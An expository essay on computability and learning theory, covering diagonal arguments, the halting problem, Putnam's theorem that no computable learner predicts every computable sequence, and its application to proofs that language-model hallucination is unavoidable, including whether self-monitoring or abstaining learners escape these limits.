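# Can reflective agents escape the diagonal limits on computable learners?

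## What are a computable learner, a diagonal argument and a reflective agent?

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a computer program can solve, given unlimited time and memory. Many of its negative results rest on the diagonal argument, which takes a list of objects and builds a new object that differs from each of them. Georg Cantor used it in the late nineteenth century to show that no list contains all the real numbers. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing applied it to formal proofs and to computing machines. The philosopher Hilary Putnam applied it to learning in 1963, as Sterkenburg recounts in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026). Putnam proved that no learning program comes to predict every computable sequence correctly. Running a given program and writing down the opposite of each prediction produces a sequence that defeats it.

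A reflective agent can inspect its own reasoning and act on what it finds. It might notice that its predictions keep failing and try something else. Whether that lets it escape the diagonal limits depends on what exactly "program", "learner" and "reflective" mean.

### Programs and the functions they compute

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow step by step. It takes a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) as input and either halts with a number as output or runs forever. The input can also be a text or a record of observations, since a simple code turns any finite string of symbols into a number. The choice of programming language doesn't affect what can be computed. In the 1930s, Gödel, Turing and Alonzo Church proposed different exact definitions of computability, which all turned out to be equivalent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s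 Incompleteness Theorems* recounts.

A function is computable if some program works out its values. For example, a program might take an input n and try 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a number whose square is n. On input 9 it halts with 3. On input 10 it searches forever, so the function it computes has no value there. Logicians call a function with such gaps partial, and a function with a value at every input total. A programmer could prevent the endless search here by making the program stop once the squares exceed n. But no general method can detect endless searches in every program, because the halting problem is undecidable.

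A machine can list all programs because each one is a finite text. It lists them from shortest to longest, alphabetically within each length, and skips strings that break the rules of the language. A set is computably enumerable when some program lists its members one after another, possibly without end. There is also a universal program, which takes two inputs, i and x, finds program number i on the list and runs it on x. The list includes a program for every computable function, but it does not show which programs always halt.

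### The diagonal argument

Take a list of total functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, whose values are all 0 or 1. Write each function as a row of a table, with one column per input. The top left corner might look like this:

| | input 0 | input 1 | input 2 | input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f₁ | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| f₂ | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| f₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** |

The digits on the diagonal are 0, 1, 0, 0. Swapping every digit gives 1, 0, 1, 1. Doing the same along the whole diagonal defines a function d with d(n) = 1 − fₙ(n). This function differs from f₀ at input 0, from f₁ at input 1, and in general from fₙ at input n, so it is not on the list.

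Suppose a program can compute any entry in the table from its row and column. Then d is also computable, because a program can find d(n) by computing fₙ(n) and subtracting it from 1. Any computable list of total computable functions therefore leaves out a total computable function. Sterkenburg applies the argument to functions whose values can be any number, adding 1 to each diagonal entry instead of swapping 0 and 1, and concludes that no program can list all and only the total computable functions. Such a list still exists mathematically, since there are no more total computable functions than there are programs.

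The diagonal argument yields no contradiction for partial functions, which can be undefined at some inputs. Write U(i, x) for the result of running program number i on input x, and let d(x) = U(x, x) + 1. Some program, say number j, computes d. At input j, the definition requires U(j, j) = U(j, j) + 1. No number satisfies this equation, so program j runs forever on input j, and d is undefined there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020), a class of functions can contain its own universal function if its members need not be total.

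How much a diagonal argument proves depends on the list it starts from. The primitive recursive functions are, roughly, those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. A program can list them all, and David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used this in 1934 to construct a diagonal function that is computable but not primitive recursive. Ord and Kieu make the same point in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* about imaginary machines more powerful than any program. A contradiction arises only if machines of some type can compute the diagonal function for that same type. A stronger machine could compute the diagonal function for ordinary programs without contradiction, because the machine is not on the list of those programs.

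### Why no program decides halting

*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the now standard proof that no program can determine, for every program p and input x, whether p halts on x. Suppose that a program H could do this. We could then write a program q that takes the text of any program p and calls H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. q loops forever if H returns yes and halts if H returns no. When q is run on its own text, it therefore halts exactly when it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

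This is the table again, with programs as rows, program texts as columns, and a 1 wherever the program halts on that text. H would compute every entry, and q would be a program whose row is the swapped diagonal.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right in every case. Many individual programs are still easy to decide, and we can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. A machine can list all the cases of halting by running every program on every input in rotation, a few steps at a time. It can't do the same for the cases that never halt, because we could then decide any case by waiting for it to appear on one of the two lists.

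Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. No program can decide from the text of an arbitrary program whether its function has a given property, unless all computable functions have that property or none do. For example, no program can decide whether an arbitrary program always returns an output, or whether it adds correctly.

Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur in Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with the halting theorem, and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. Among other things, he proved that it is undecidable whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, a problem exactly as hard as the halting problem. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

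### Programs that use their own text

In the proof, q receives its own text as input. Kleene showed in 1938 that a program can obtain its own text without being given it. By his recursion theorem, a programmer can include the line "let n be the text of this program" and then use n in any computable way. Formally, for every computable function f of two inputs, there is a program n that outputs f(n, y) on any input y. It follows that some program prints only its own text.

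The text can include a recipe for itself instead of aomplete copy, which would have to be finished before it could be inserted. An English example is the instruction: write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it writes out the instruction itself.

Hamkins and Nenu use the theorem to show that no program can print the digits of the sum of two numbers when given programs that print the decimal digits of each. Suppose such an adder existed. Let program a print 0.222… forever. Let program b start printing 0.777… while it runs the adder on a's text and its own. If the adder's output begins 0.9, b switches to printing 8s, which pushes the true sum above 1. If the output begins 1.0, b switches to 0s, which keeps the sum below 1. The adder is wrong either way, and if it never prints a first digit,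 it also fails. A world that defeats a learner is built the same way, except that it needs only the learner's text and not its own.

By the recursion theorem, a programmer can write a program that accesses its own code and computes with it. These abilities alone therefore do not let a reflective agent do anything that programs cannot.

### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference explicit enough for a program to check whether a given text is a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it proves at least one of the two for every statement in its language. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as improved by J. Barkley Rosser, is that no consistent formal system containing a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is complete. The second is that no consistent formal system containing slightly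 more arithmetic proves its own consistency.

A weaker version of the first theorem follows from the halting problem. Suppose a system can express "program p halts on input x" and proves statements of this kind, or their negations, only when they are true. If the system were complete, a program could decide halting by going through all possible proofs in order until it found one that p halts on x or one that it does not. Since no program decides halting, the system is incomplete.

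Gödel's own proof also produces a specific unprovable sentence. For each suitable system F, a diagonal construction yields an arithmetical sentence G, called a Gödel sentence, that F proves equivalent to the claim that G has no proof in F. If F is consistent, G has no proof in F and is therefore true. A program can write out G from a specification of F.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that unprovability is always relative to a system, so the first theorem does not show that some truths are beyond all proof. Adding G to F as an axiom gives G a one-line proof, but the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own, and so does every further consistent extension whose axioms a program can recognise. The second theorem does not rule out a convincing proof that F is consistent, by means that go beyond F. The theorems also do not apply to every theory. The arithmetic of addition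 without multiplication is complete, and so is Euclidean geometry in Alfred Tarski's formulation. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from the two theorems that human minds surpass every machine.

### Learners, and what "fixed" means

A learner is a function from data to predictions or hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Formal Learning Theory* defines it as a function that assigns a hypothesis to every finite sequence of evidence. In Sterkenburg's work on prediction, the input is a finite string of 0s and 1s, and the output is a probability for each possible next digit. For example, after n digits of which k were 1s, Laplace's rule of succession assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next digit being 1. After 1, 1, 0, 1, that probability is 4/6. A learner is computable if one program produces its output for every finite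 string.

The definition covers what a learner would predict on data that never arrive, as well as the predictions it actually makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) accordingly refers to assessing "dispositions for forming beliefs". Its first example is an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. One method is to conjecture that they are once the first raven turns out to be black, and to drop the conjecture if a raven of another colour appears. An ornithologist who follows this method changes her belief on seeing a white raven, but her method stays the same because it already specified that change.

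A learner can be fixed while its beliefs change. Turing (1950) discussed this as a paradox about learning machines. If a machine's rules describe everything it will do, whatever happens to it, how can those rules change? Turing answered that the rules of operation don't change. Learning alters only more limited rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, which stays in force while ordinary laws change.

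The same point in symbols: suppose an agent has an internal state, which it updates after each observation and consults for each prediction.

new state = update(old state, observation)

prediction = predict(state)

If "update" and "predict" are programs, they can be combined into a single program that starts from the initial state, applies "update" once for each observation so far, and applies "predict" to the result. This program computes a function from the data to the prediction, even if the state never settles. The state can be arbitrarily complex, and can include a record of past errors or the rules by which the agent interprets its next observation.

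Some agents do not fit this description. If an engineer replaces "update" halfway through a run for reasons of her own, the later predictions no longer follow from the original program and the observations. Coin tosses have a similar effect. The description fits again if we count the engineer's edits or the results of the tosses as further data, so anyone who claims that an agent is not fixed must specify what counts as its data.

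### Reflective agents

Computer scientists have had a working notion of reflection since the 1980s. Maes's *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* defines a reflective system as a computational system that contains a representation of itself and is causally connected to what it represents. In her example of a causal connection, a program stores the position of a robot arm it controls. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. A reflective system has this kind of connection to its own computation, so changing its representation of itself changes its behaviour. Her examples of reflection are mostly mundane, such as keeping performance statistics and choosing which computation to pursue next, but they include the self-modification of learning systems.

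Many of the languages Maes surveys involve, in principle, an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one below it. In practice, a second interpreter written in another language stands in for the tower, so a finite program can implement an unlimited regress of self-inspection. Maes was writing about the design of programming languages, and every reflective system in her sense is a program by definition. In the broader sense, a reflective agent is any agent that can represent its own reasoning and act on it, whether or not it is a program. People are reflective agents, and whether a program could reproduce what they do is disputed.

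Four reflective capacities might seem to offer a way out of Putnam's theorem:

1. Monitoring answers. A component of the agent, the monitor, inspects each proposed answer and accepts it, changes it or withholds it. Learning theorists write "?" for an output that expresses no opinion.
2. Revising answers. The agent can take back what it said earlier in reply to the same question and say something else, which learning theorists call a mind change.
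3. Acquiring new hypotheses. The agent comes to consider explanations that were not among those it started with.
4. Extending or rewriting itself. The agent adds axioms to the system in which it reasons, or replaces parts of its own program.

Putnam's theorem applies to an agent whenever a single program computes the agent's next prediction from the data so far. A new capacity takes the agent outside the theorem only if no single program computes its predictions any longer, or if it no longer gives a prediction at every step. Otherwise the agent is still a learner covered by the theorem, with a longer program and its own hard sequence.

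A reflective agent may well predict the sequence that its unreflective predecessor failed to predict, but this does not show that it escapes the diagonal limits. Every computable sequence is easy for some learner, such as one whose program already includes the program for that sequence. The theorem gives a different hard sequence for each learner. For a reflective agent, that sequence does the opposite of the agent's final predictions, after all its monitoring and rewriting.

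## What does diagonalization prove about a computable learner?

Putnam aimed his 1963 argument at Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who was developing an inductive logic, meaning a formal rule for how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis. Putnam treated such a rule as the design of a learning machine, and set out to prove that there can be no "cleverest possible" learning machine. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reconstructs the two conditions that Putnam placed on it:

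1. If the observations follow a computable pattern, the machine must at some point start giving the correct next observation a probability above one half, and never stop doing so.
2. The machine must follow an explicit method. For any computable pattern, there must be a way to compute how many more confirming observations would push the probability of the next one above one half.

Putnam proved that no machine meets both conditions. One of his examples of a pattern was a sequence in which the prime-numbered positions are red. He argued that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so any adequate reconstruction of those methods must be able to do so too. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, and that he would consider only laws of "finite span", in which each observation depends on a fixed number of observations just before it. Putnam's theorem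 is about learners that have to succeed in every computable world, where a world is whatever produces the data. Carnap's restriction reduces the set of worlds in which the learner has to succeed.

### The theorem and its proof

In the modern version, a learner p converges on an infinite sequence if the probability it gives to the actual next digit approaches 1. Diagonalization proves that no computable learner converges on every computable sequence.

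Sterkenburg gives a short proof. Given a program that computes p, we can build a sequence one digit at a time by running the program on the digits so far. The next digit is 1 if p gives 1 a probability of at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. This procedure is a program, so the sequence is computable. But p never gives the correct next digit a probability above 0.5, so the probabilities it gives to the correct digits cannot approach 1.

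Some programs only approximate their probabilities, to whatever accuracy we ask for. Comparing such a probability with exactly 0.5 might take forever, but a rough comparison is enough. We can approximate the probability of 1 to within 0.01, write 1 if the approximation is at most 0.5, and write 0 otherwise. The program then never assigns a probability above 0.51 to the digit we write.

Putnam's second condition is weaker than computability, but a similar construction works. The sequence starts with a run of 1s long enough that the machine gives another 1 a probability above one half. The second condition makes this length computable. A 0 comes next, and then the pattern repeats with another run of 1s. The machine may be right most of the time on this sequence, but it is wrong at each of the infinitely many 0s.

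Guessing at random doesn't help either. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) points out that a program can simulate a randomised learner closely enough to estimate how likely it is to guess 1, then output the digit the learner is less likely to guess, so the learner does no better than a coin toss.

### Laplace's rule in its own bad world

With Laplace's rule, (k + 1)/(n + 2), as the learner, the first four steps of the bad world look like this:

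| Digits so far | Probability of 1 | Next digit | Probability the rule gave to that digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |

The sequence alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. This pattern is easy to spot, but the rule never assigns the actual next digit a probability above one half.

Log loss measures how bad these predictions are. A prediction that gave probability q to the digit that came has a loss of −log₂ q bits. The loss is 0 for full confidence in the right digit and 1 bit for a prediction that treats the digit as a fair coin flip. Over the four steps, Laplace's rule loses 1 + 1.58 + 1 + 1.32 bits, or about 4.91 bits, while the fair-coin prediction loses 4. After 1,000 digits, the totals are about 1,004.7 bits and 1,000 bits. A learner that predicts with certainty that the digits alternate, starting with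 1, has no loss, so the regret of Laplace's rule relative to that learner grows by at least one bit per digit.

Half of the digits are 1s, and the probability Laplace's rule gives to a 1 correctly approaches one half. The rule still fails because it counts the digits but ignores their order. A learner that tracks order would predict this sequence, but the same construction would then produce a different sequence on which that learner fails.

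### Each learner has a different bad world

Another learner predicts 1 at the start and afterwards always predicts the opposite of the latest digit. It is perfect on 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., the sequence that defeats Laplace's rule. The sequence that defeats this learner is all zeros, because it predicts 1 at the start and again after every zero. Laplace's rule does well on that sequence. After n zeros, it gives another zero a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches 1.

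The order of the words "every" and "some" therefore matters a great deal:

- For every computable learner, there is some computable sequence on which it fails. Putnam proved this.
- There is some computable sequence on which every computable learner fails. This is false.

The second statement is false because, for every computable sequence, there is a computable learner with the program for that sequence built in. Legg notes that such a learner is only slightly longer than the program.

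Combining Laplace's rule with the alternating learner produces another computable learner, which has its own bad world. Adding a third learner to handle that world produces yet another computable learner with a bad world. Solomonoff's mixture combines all computable predictors and converges on every computable sequence, but no program can compute it. Putnam thought that scientists do better by choosing among hypotheses as people propose them, which he called the hypothetico-deductive method.

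### Which patterns a computable learner can learn

In the 1970s, Soviet mathematicians worked out how much a single learner can achieve. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* presents their results for learners that predict a definite next digit. Such a learner learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many wrong predictions and, from some point on, always answers.

Jānis Bārzdiņš proved in 1972 that some learner that always answers can learn every sequence in a class exactly when a program can compute a table whose rows include them all. In one half of the proof, a program lists every finite string of digits and continues each one forever with the predictions of a given learner of this kind. This produces a computable table. It contains every sequence the learner can learn, because after the learner's last mistake the sequence continues exactly as predicted. Changing every digit on the table's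 diagonal therefore gives a computable sequence that the learner cannot learn.

Given a table whose rows are sequences, a learner can predict from the first row that agrees with the data so far. If the true sequence is in the table, each mistake rules out a row above it. There are finitely many such rows, so the learner makes finitely many mistakes. If we add every sequence that ends in all 0s to the table, some row always agrees with the data so far, so the learner can always make a prediction.

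In 1974, Karlis Podnieks proved that even learners that sometimes run forever without answering cannot learn every computable sequence. If one could, a program could build a sequence by repeatedly searching for a continuation of the digits so far after which the learner makes a prediction, adding that continuation, and then adding the opposite of the prediction. The search always succeeds because the learner must eventually answer on every computable sequence. The resulting sequence is computable, but the learner makes infinitely many wrong predictions on it, which contradicts the assumption that it can learn every computable sequence.

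A year later Podnieks found a learner whose error rate falls to zero on every computable sequence. After n digits, it runs the programs numbered up to log₂ n in rotation until one of them reproduces all n digits and outputs another, then predicts that digit. A program that causes a wrong prediction never agrees with the data again, so each program causes at most one, and the learner makes at most about 20 wrong predictions in the first million digits. But it may give no answer until it has seen around 2ᴺ digits, where N is the number of a program for the sequence, and on sequences that no program produces it may never answer again. A learner that always answers can't match this error rate, because every prediction it makes in its diagonal world is wrong.

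### Naming the program behind the data

In 1967, E. Mark Gold defined a different task, in which the learner names a program after each observation instead of predicting the next digit. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on a program that produces the whole sequence, which is called identification in the limit. No computable learner can do this for every computable sequence. The proof again constructs, for any given computable learner, a computable sequence that the learner fails to identify.

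Suppose a computable learner could eventually settle on a correct program for every computable binary sequence. After it has seen some digits and output a program, the digits could continue with 0s forever or with 1s forever. The program is wrong for at least one of these two sequences, so on that sequence the learner must eventually output a different program. We can search through longer and longer runs of 0s and of 1s until we find one that makes the learner change its answer, then add that run to the data. Repeating this gives a computable sequence on which the learner changes its answer infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that it settles.

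Lenore and Manuel Blum studied both tasks in 1975. An example that goes back to them and to Bārzdiņš shows how much a learner can lose if it must always answer. Call a sequence self-describing if it starts with k 0s followed by a 1, and program number k produces the whole sequence. A learner can predict 0 until the first 1 appears, count the 0s to find k, and then run program k to predict the rest. It makes one mistake on each self-describing sequence. On other sequences, program k may run forever, so the learner doesn't always answer.

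No computable learner that always answers can learn all the self-describing sequences, which are those that begin with k 0s and a 1, where k is the number of a program that outputs the whole sequence. By Kleene's recursion theorem, we can write a program that obtains its own number k, outputs k 0s and a 1, and then outputs the opposite of whatever the learner predicts. The learner gets every digit after the first 1 wrong, even though the sequence begins with the number of a program that predicts the rest.

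### Good general learners have to be complex

No computable learner can learn every computable sequence, so a natural fallback is a learner that can learn all the simple ones. Legg studied how complex such a learner has to be. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The complexity of a learner is the length of the shortest program that computes its predictions.

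A program can generate a learner's bad sequence by running the learner and doing the opposite of what it predicts. This adds only a short instruction to the learner's program, so the sequence is at most a constant c more complex than the learner. If a learner can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, its bad sequence must have complexity above n, so the learner's own complexity is more than n − c. For example, a learner that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to a million bits must itself be at least about a million bits long.

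A very simple learner can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a learner that always predicts 0 succeeds on any sequence that starts with a billion random digits and continues with 0s. Legg's bound applies only to learners that can learn all sequences up to a given complexity.

Legg also showed that a learner of roughly n bits is enough. The learner stores h, the number of programs of length up to n that produce infinite sequences. Before each prediction, it runs all programs of length up to n until h of them have produced one digit more than it has seen, then predicts from the first of these that agrees with the data. In the long run only programs with infinite outputs get that far, so the learner eventually predicts correctly.

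Someone has to supply the number h, though, because no program can compute it for every n. If one could, a single learner could raise n as the data came in and learn every computable sequence, which Putnam's theorem rules out. So knowing that a good learner exists for each level of complexity doesn't give us a method for finding these learners.

The bound also holds for complexity measures that count computing time. Swapping a digit takes almost no time, so a fast learner has a bad sequence that is nearly as fast to generate.

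### The argument applied to language models

A large language model is a program trained on a large collection of examples to continue a text piece by piece. Its fluent but false answers are called hallucinations. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) used the diagonal argument to prove that no training procedure can rule out hallucinations for every computable set of correct answers.

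Their set-up starts from a list of all possible questions, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. A truth function f gives the one correct answer to each. Training shows the model pairs of questions and correct answers, and the model passes through a series of states: untrained, trained on one pair, trained on two pairs, and so on. A model hallucinates, in their sense, if every one of its states gives a wrong answer to at least one question. They proved three main theorems:

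1. For any list of models that a program can produce, there is a computable truth function for which every state of every model on the list gives at least one wrong answer.
2. For any such list, there is a computable truth function for which every state of every model gives infinitely many wrong answers.
3. For any single computable model, there are truth functions that have both effects on all its states.

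The proof of Theorem 1 puts all states of all the models into one list and sets the correct answer to question sₖ to anything other than state k's answer. For Theorem 2, the correct answer to sₖ differs from the answers of all states numbered 0 to k, so state 5, for example, is wrong on s₅ and every later question. Theorem 3 follows from applying the other two to a list with only one model.

The theorems cover every stage of training because each trained state is a row in the table, and the truth function differs from every row. The trained states depend on the correct answers, which in turn depend on the trained states, but this is not circular if training goes through the questions in order. A state that has seen j question-answer pairs then depends only on the answers to the first j questions. Its number on the list is at least j, so the construction fixes those answers before it reaches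 the question that state must get wrong. For a single model, this is Putnam's argument with answers in place of digits. The model trains on the first k answers, and the next correct answer is one it does not give.

Theorem 1 shows that a single world can defeat many models. Xu and colleagues apply it to all models whose running time is polynomial in the length of the input, which in their view includes every existing language model. The world still does not defeat every computable model, because a slower program outside this set computes its truth function.

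The proofs assume that the model learns about the truth function only from pairs of questions and answers. Xu and colleagues therefore say that Theorem 3 does not apply to models that get further information from databases, search engines or rules written by people. But if we install a fixed database and a fixed search program before training starts, the model and its tools together are still one computable system, with its own bad world. The exemption makes sense when the outside source supplies facts about the actual truth function that the training pairs do not contain. Letting the model check its own work adds no such facts, and Xu and colleagues conclude in a corollary that no model can prevent all its own hallucinations.

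Xu and colleagues also conclude that real models must hallucinate, because their formal world is part of the real one. This goes further than the theorems, which show that for each model there is some truth function on which it hallucinates, but not that such a function gives the correct answers to the questions people ask. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not account for hallucinations on problems that a model can compute.

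### Infinitely many errors can be rare

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal result and strengthen it by proving that there is a single assignment of acceptable answers on which every computable model fails infinitely often. No single computable sequence defeats every computable learner, but a single assignment can defeat every computable model here because no program gives acceptable answers to all the questions. By contrast, a program can compute the truth functions in the theorems of Xu and colleagues.

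Suzuki and colleagues then ask how often a model errs when questions are drawn at random from a fixed probability distribution. They assume that the training questions are drawn independently from the same distribution and have acceptable answers. Under these assumptions, they prove that some training procedure can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small, given enough data. The same procedure works for any distribution and any assignment of acceptable answers, including uncomputable assignments.

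The procedure in the proof memorises the training data. There are only finitely many questions below any given length, and very long questions are rare under any fixed distribution, so a large enough training set very probably contains nearly every question the procedure is likely to be given. For any question not in the training data, it returns an empty text.

Both results can hold because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. Suppose question i is asked with probability 1/2ⁱ, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but the probability that it gets the next question asked wrong is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

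The guarantee requires an enormous amount of data. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows about 4 × 10²⁸ different texts of 20 characters, and covering questions up to that length takes more training examples than that. Suzuki and colleagues show that this much data is unavoidable without assumptions about the language or the correct answers. They don't propose the memoriser as a practical method. They conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, and the diagonal argument does not explain them.

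I find no gap in that conclusion as far as it concerns the diagonal argument.

 The positive result, however, does not predict that real models will become reliable, since nobody can collect that much data.

It also doesn't affect Putnam's theorem. The memoriser succeeds because the same short questions recur. In sequence prediction, the input is the whole past, which grows at every step, so no input repeats. Laplace's rule could memorise all 1,000 digits of its bad sequence and still have no stored answer for the next one.

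### Later replies

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects to both sides. Against Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, he points out that real models accept only inputs of limited length, so the number of possible inputs is finite and a model with enough data and resources could in theory learn all the answers. He also rejects the assumption that each question has exactly one correct answer, since people can express the same meaning in many ways and "I don't know" is not simply a wrong answer. He is right about finite inputs, so the theorems apply only to an idealised model with no maximum input length. But a complete table of answers would be far too large to build, as the count of 20-character texts shows.

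Bowen Xu argues, against Suzuki and colleagues, that the future need not resemble the training data. For example, an AI system exploring an unfamiliar planet could not rely on meeting the questions it trained on. He concludes that errors of generalisation are inevitable in an open world. This is the problem of induction, which he traces to David Hume, and it would arise even for a learner with unlimited computing power. His argument therefore does not support the claim that language models err because they are computable.

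Other papers have extended the diagonal result. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) adapts it to models that give probabilities to many answers, by making each model's most probable answer to a chosen question incorrect. The proof describes an exhaustive list of all such models and a computable truth function that no model on the list matches. These two claims cannot both hold if the list includes every program that always answers, because a program for the truth function would be on the list too. The argument works for narrower lists, such as models with a fixed limit on their running time. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also uses diagonalization to argue that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". Infinitely many errors do not establish that hallucination is pervasive, as the example with probability 1/2ⁱ shows.

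According to Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, it follows directly from the undecidability results of the 1930s that a model that must answer every yes-or-no question cannot avoid false answers. He stresses that such worst-case theorems do not estimate how often deployed systems hallucinate. A system that may abstain can avoid false answers by never answering, so the question becomes how many correct answers it can guarantee without giving false ones.

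Research that started from Gold's work has also moved towards easier tasks. In one version of his problem, the learner sees sentences from an unknown language and must identify the language. Dana Angluin proved strong impossibility results for this task in 1980. But a learner that only has to produce new correct sentences can succeed after finitely many errors for any countable collection of possible languages. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) relaxes the task further by allowing infinitely many errors and limiting only their rate. Learners can then succeed on more collections of languages, although for some collections no algorithm succeeds at any permitted error rate.

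## Does a learner that monitors its own answers avoid the guaranteed errors?

A learner that monitors its own answers still makes the guaranteed errors if the monitor is a program that always halts. By checking each prediction before the learner commits to it, the monitor can repair any particular failure we know about. But the learner and the monitor together are still one computable learner, so Putnam's theorem applies to the pair.

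### Learner and monitor make one learner

The argument has four steps:

1. Let L be a program that turns any finite string of data x into a prediction L(x).
2. Let M be a monitor, a program that takes the data and the proposed prediction and returns a final prediction M(x, L(x)).
3. Write a program L′ that runs L on x, passes the result to M and outputs whatever M returns. Since L and M always halt, so does L′, which makes it a computable learner.
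4. Apply Putnam's construction to L′. The result is a computable sequence on which L′ never gives the actual next digit a probability above one half.

It makes no difference how M works, whether it reads L's code, keeps a record of past errors, or runs L a hundred times with different settings and takes a vote, because a program can do all of this.

M can correctly predict the sequence built against L alone by running the same construction against L and outputting the resulting digit. This method fails on the sequence built against L′, where each digit is the opposite of M's own final prediction. If M simulated L′ to compute that digit, the simulation would contain another simulation of L′, and so on, so M would never halt.

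Adding a second monitor that checks the first gives M₂(x, M₁(x, L(x))), which is still one program. The same holds for any finite number of monitors. It also holds for an infinite sequence of monitors if one program generates the code of monitor k for every k and computes how many monitors to consult at each step. Without a rule for when to stop, the agent might keep consulting monitors and never make a prediction.

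*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives a general rule that accounts for outside information. A program could decide anything a self-improving process can decide as a whole, if the program had access to the process's starting resources and the outside information the process used.

### A monitor for Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule fails on the alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... because it ignores order. Suppose we add a monitor that looks at the last four digits. If they alternate, it replaces the rule's prediction with a probability of 0.9 that the alternation continues. Otherwise it keeps the rule's prediction.

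The bad sequence for this pair starts with the same four digits as before, because the monitor can't act until it has seen four. It then continues as follows:

| Digits so far | Source of the prediction | Probability of 1 | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | monitor | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | Laplace's rule | 3/7 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | Laplace's rule | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | Laplace's rule | 5/9 | 0 |

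So the sequence begins 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the block 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 repeats forever. Once in every block, after four alternating digits, the monitor confidently predicts a 1 and is wrong.

The log losses after 1,000 digits, in bits, show what the patch gains and what it costs:

| | Alternating sequence | New bad sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule alone | 1,005 | 1,005 |
| Laplace's rule with the monitor | 156 | 1,390 |
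| Fair-coin prediction | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The monitor almost completely fixes the old failure. On the new sequence it does more harm than good, because each confident error adds 3.32 bits of loss, compared with 1 bit for the rule without the monitor. The monitor is still worth having if alternating sequences are common and the six-digit block is rare, but Putnam's theorem includes no assumption about which computable worlds are common.

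### Language models that check themselves

Xu and colleagues derive the same result for language models in a corollary on self-checking. If a model could prevent all its own hallucinations, then for every computable truth function, some trained state of the model would answer every question correctly. Their Theorem 3 rules this out.

They apply the corollary to prompts that ask a model to reason step by step, reflect on a draft or verify it. They also treat an ensemble, in which several models answer together, as a single model. They accept that such methods can reduce errors. For example, a good prompt can steer a model from the obvious recursive way to compute Fibonacci numbers, which takes exponential time, to a method that takes linear time. The corollary rules out only a self-check that removes every error in every computable world.

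For yes-or-no questions, perfect checking is as hard as perfect answering, because a monitor that could always detect whether "yes" is wrong could also be used to find the right answer. Questions with several right answers are more complicated, since finding one correct answer doesn't show whether a different answer is also correct.

### Abstention and coverage

A monitor can also withhold an answer. Putnam's theorem doesn't cover an agent that does this, and the agent could avoid all errors by never answering. But Xu and colleagues point out that however many questions a model declines, its first answer to a question outside its training data is wrong in some computable world.

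In sequence prediction, the diagonal construction writes the opposite of each prediction the agent makes. If the agent can also abstain, the construction needs one extra rule, which is to write 0 whenever the agent abstains. If the agent is computable and always either predicts or abstains, the sequence is computable, and every prediction the agent makes on it is wrong. The agent therefore either makes infinitely many errors or eventually abstains forever, even though some other program predicts the sequence perfectly.

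Suppose a monitor lets Laplace's rule predict a digit only when the rule gives that digit a probability above 0.6. On the alternating sequence, the agent makes one wrong prediction, after the first 1, and then abstains forever. The agent's own bad sequence begins 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. Whenever the agent abstains, the next digit is 0, and this continues until the rule gives another 0 a probability above 0.6. The agent then predicts 0, but the next digit is 1. This happens infinitely often, so the monitor makes errors less frequent but doesn't eliminate them.

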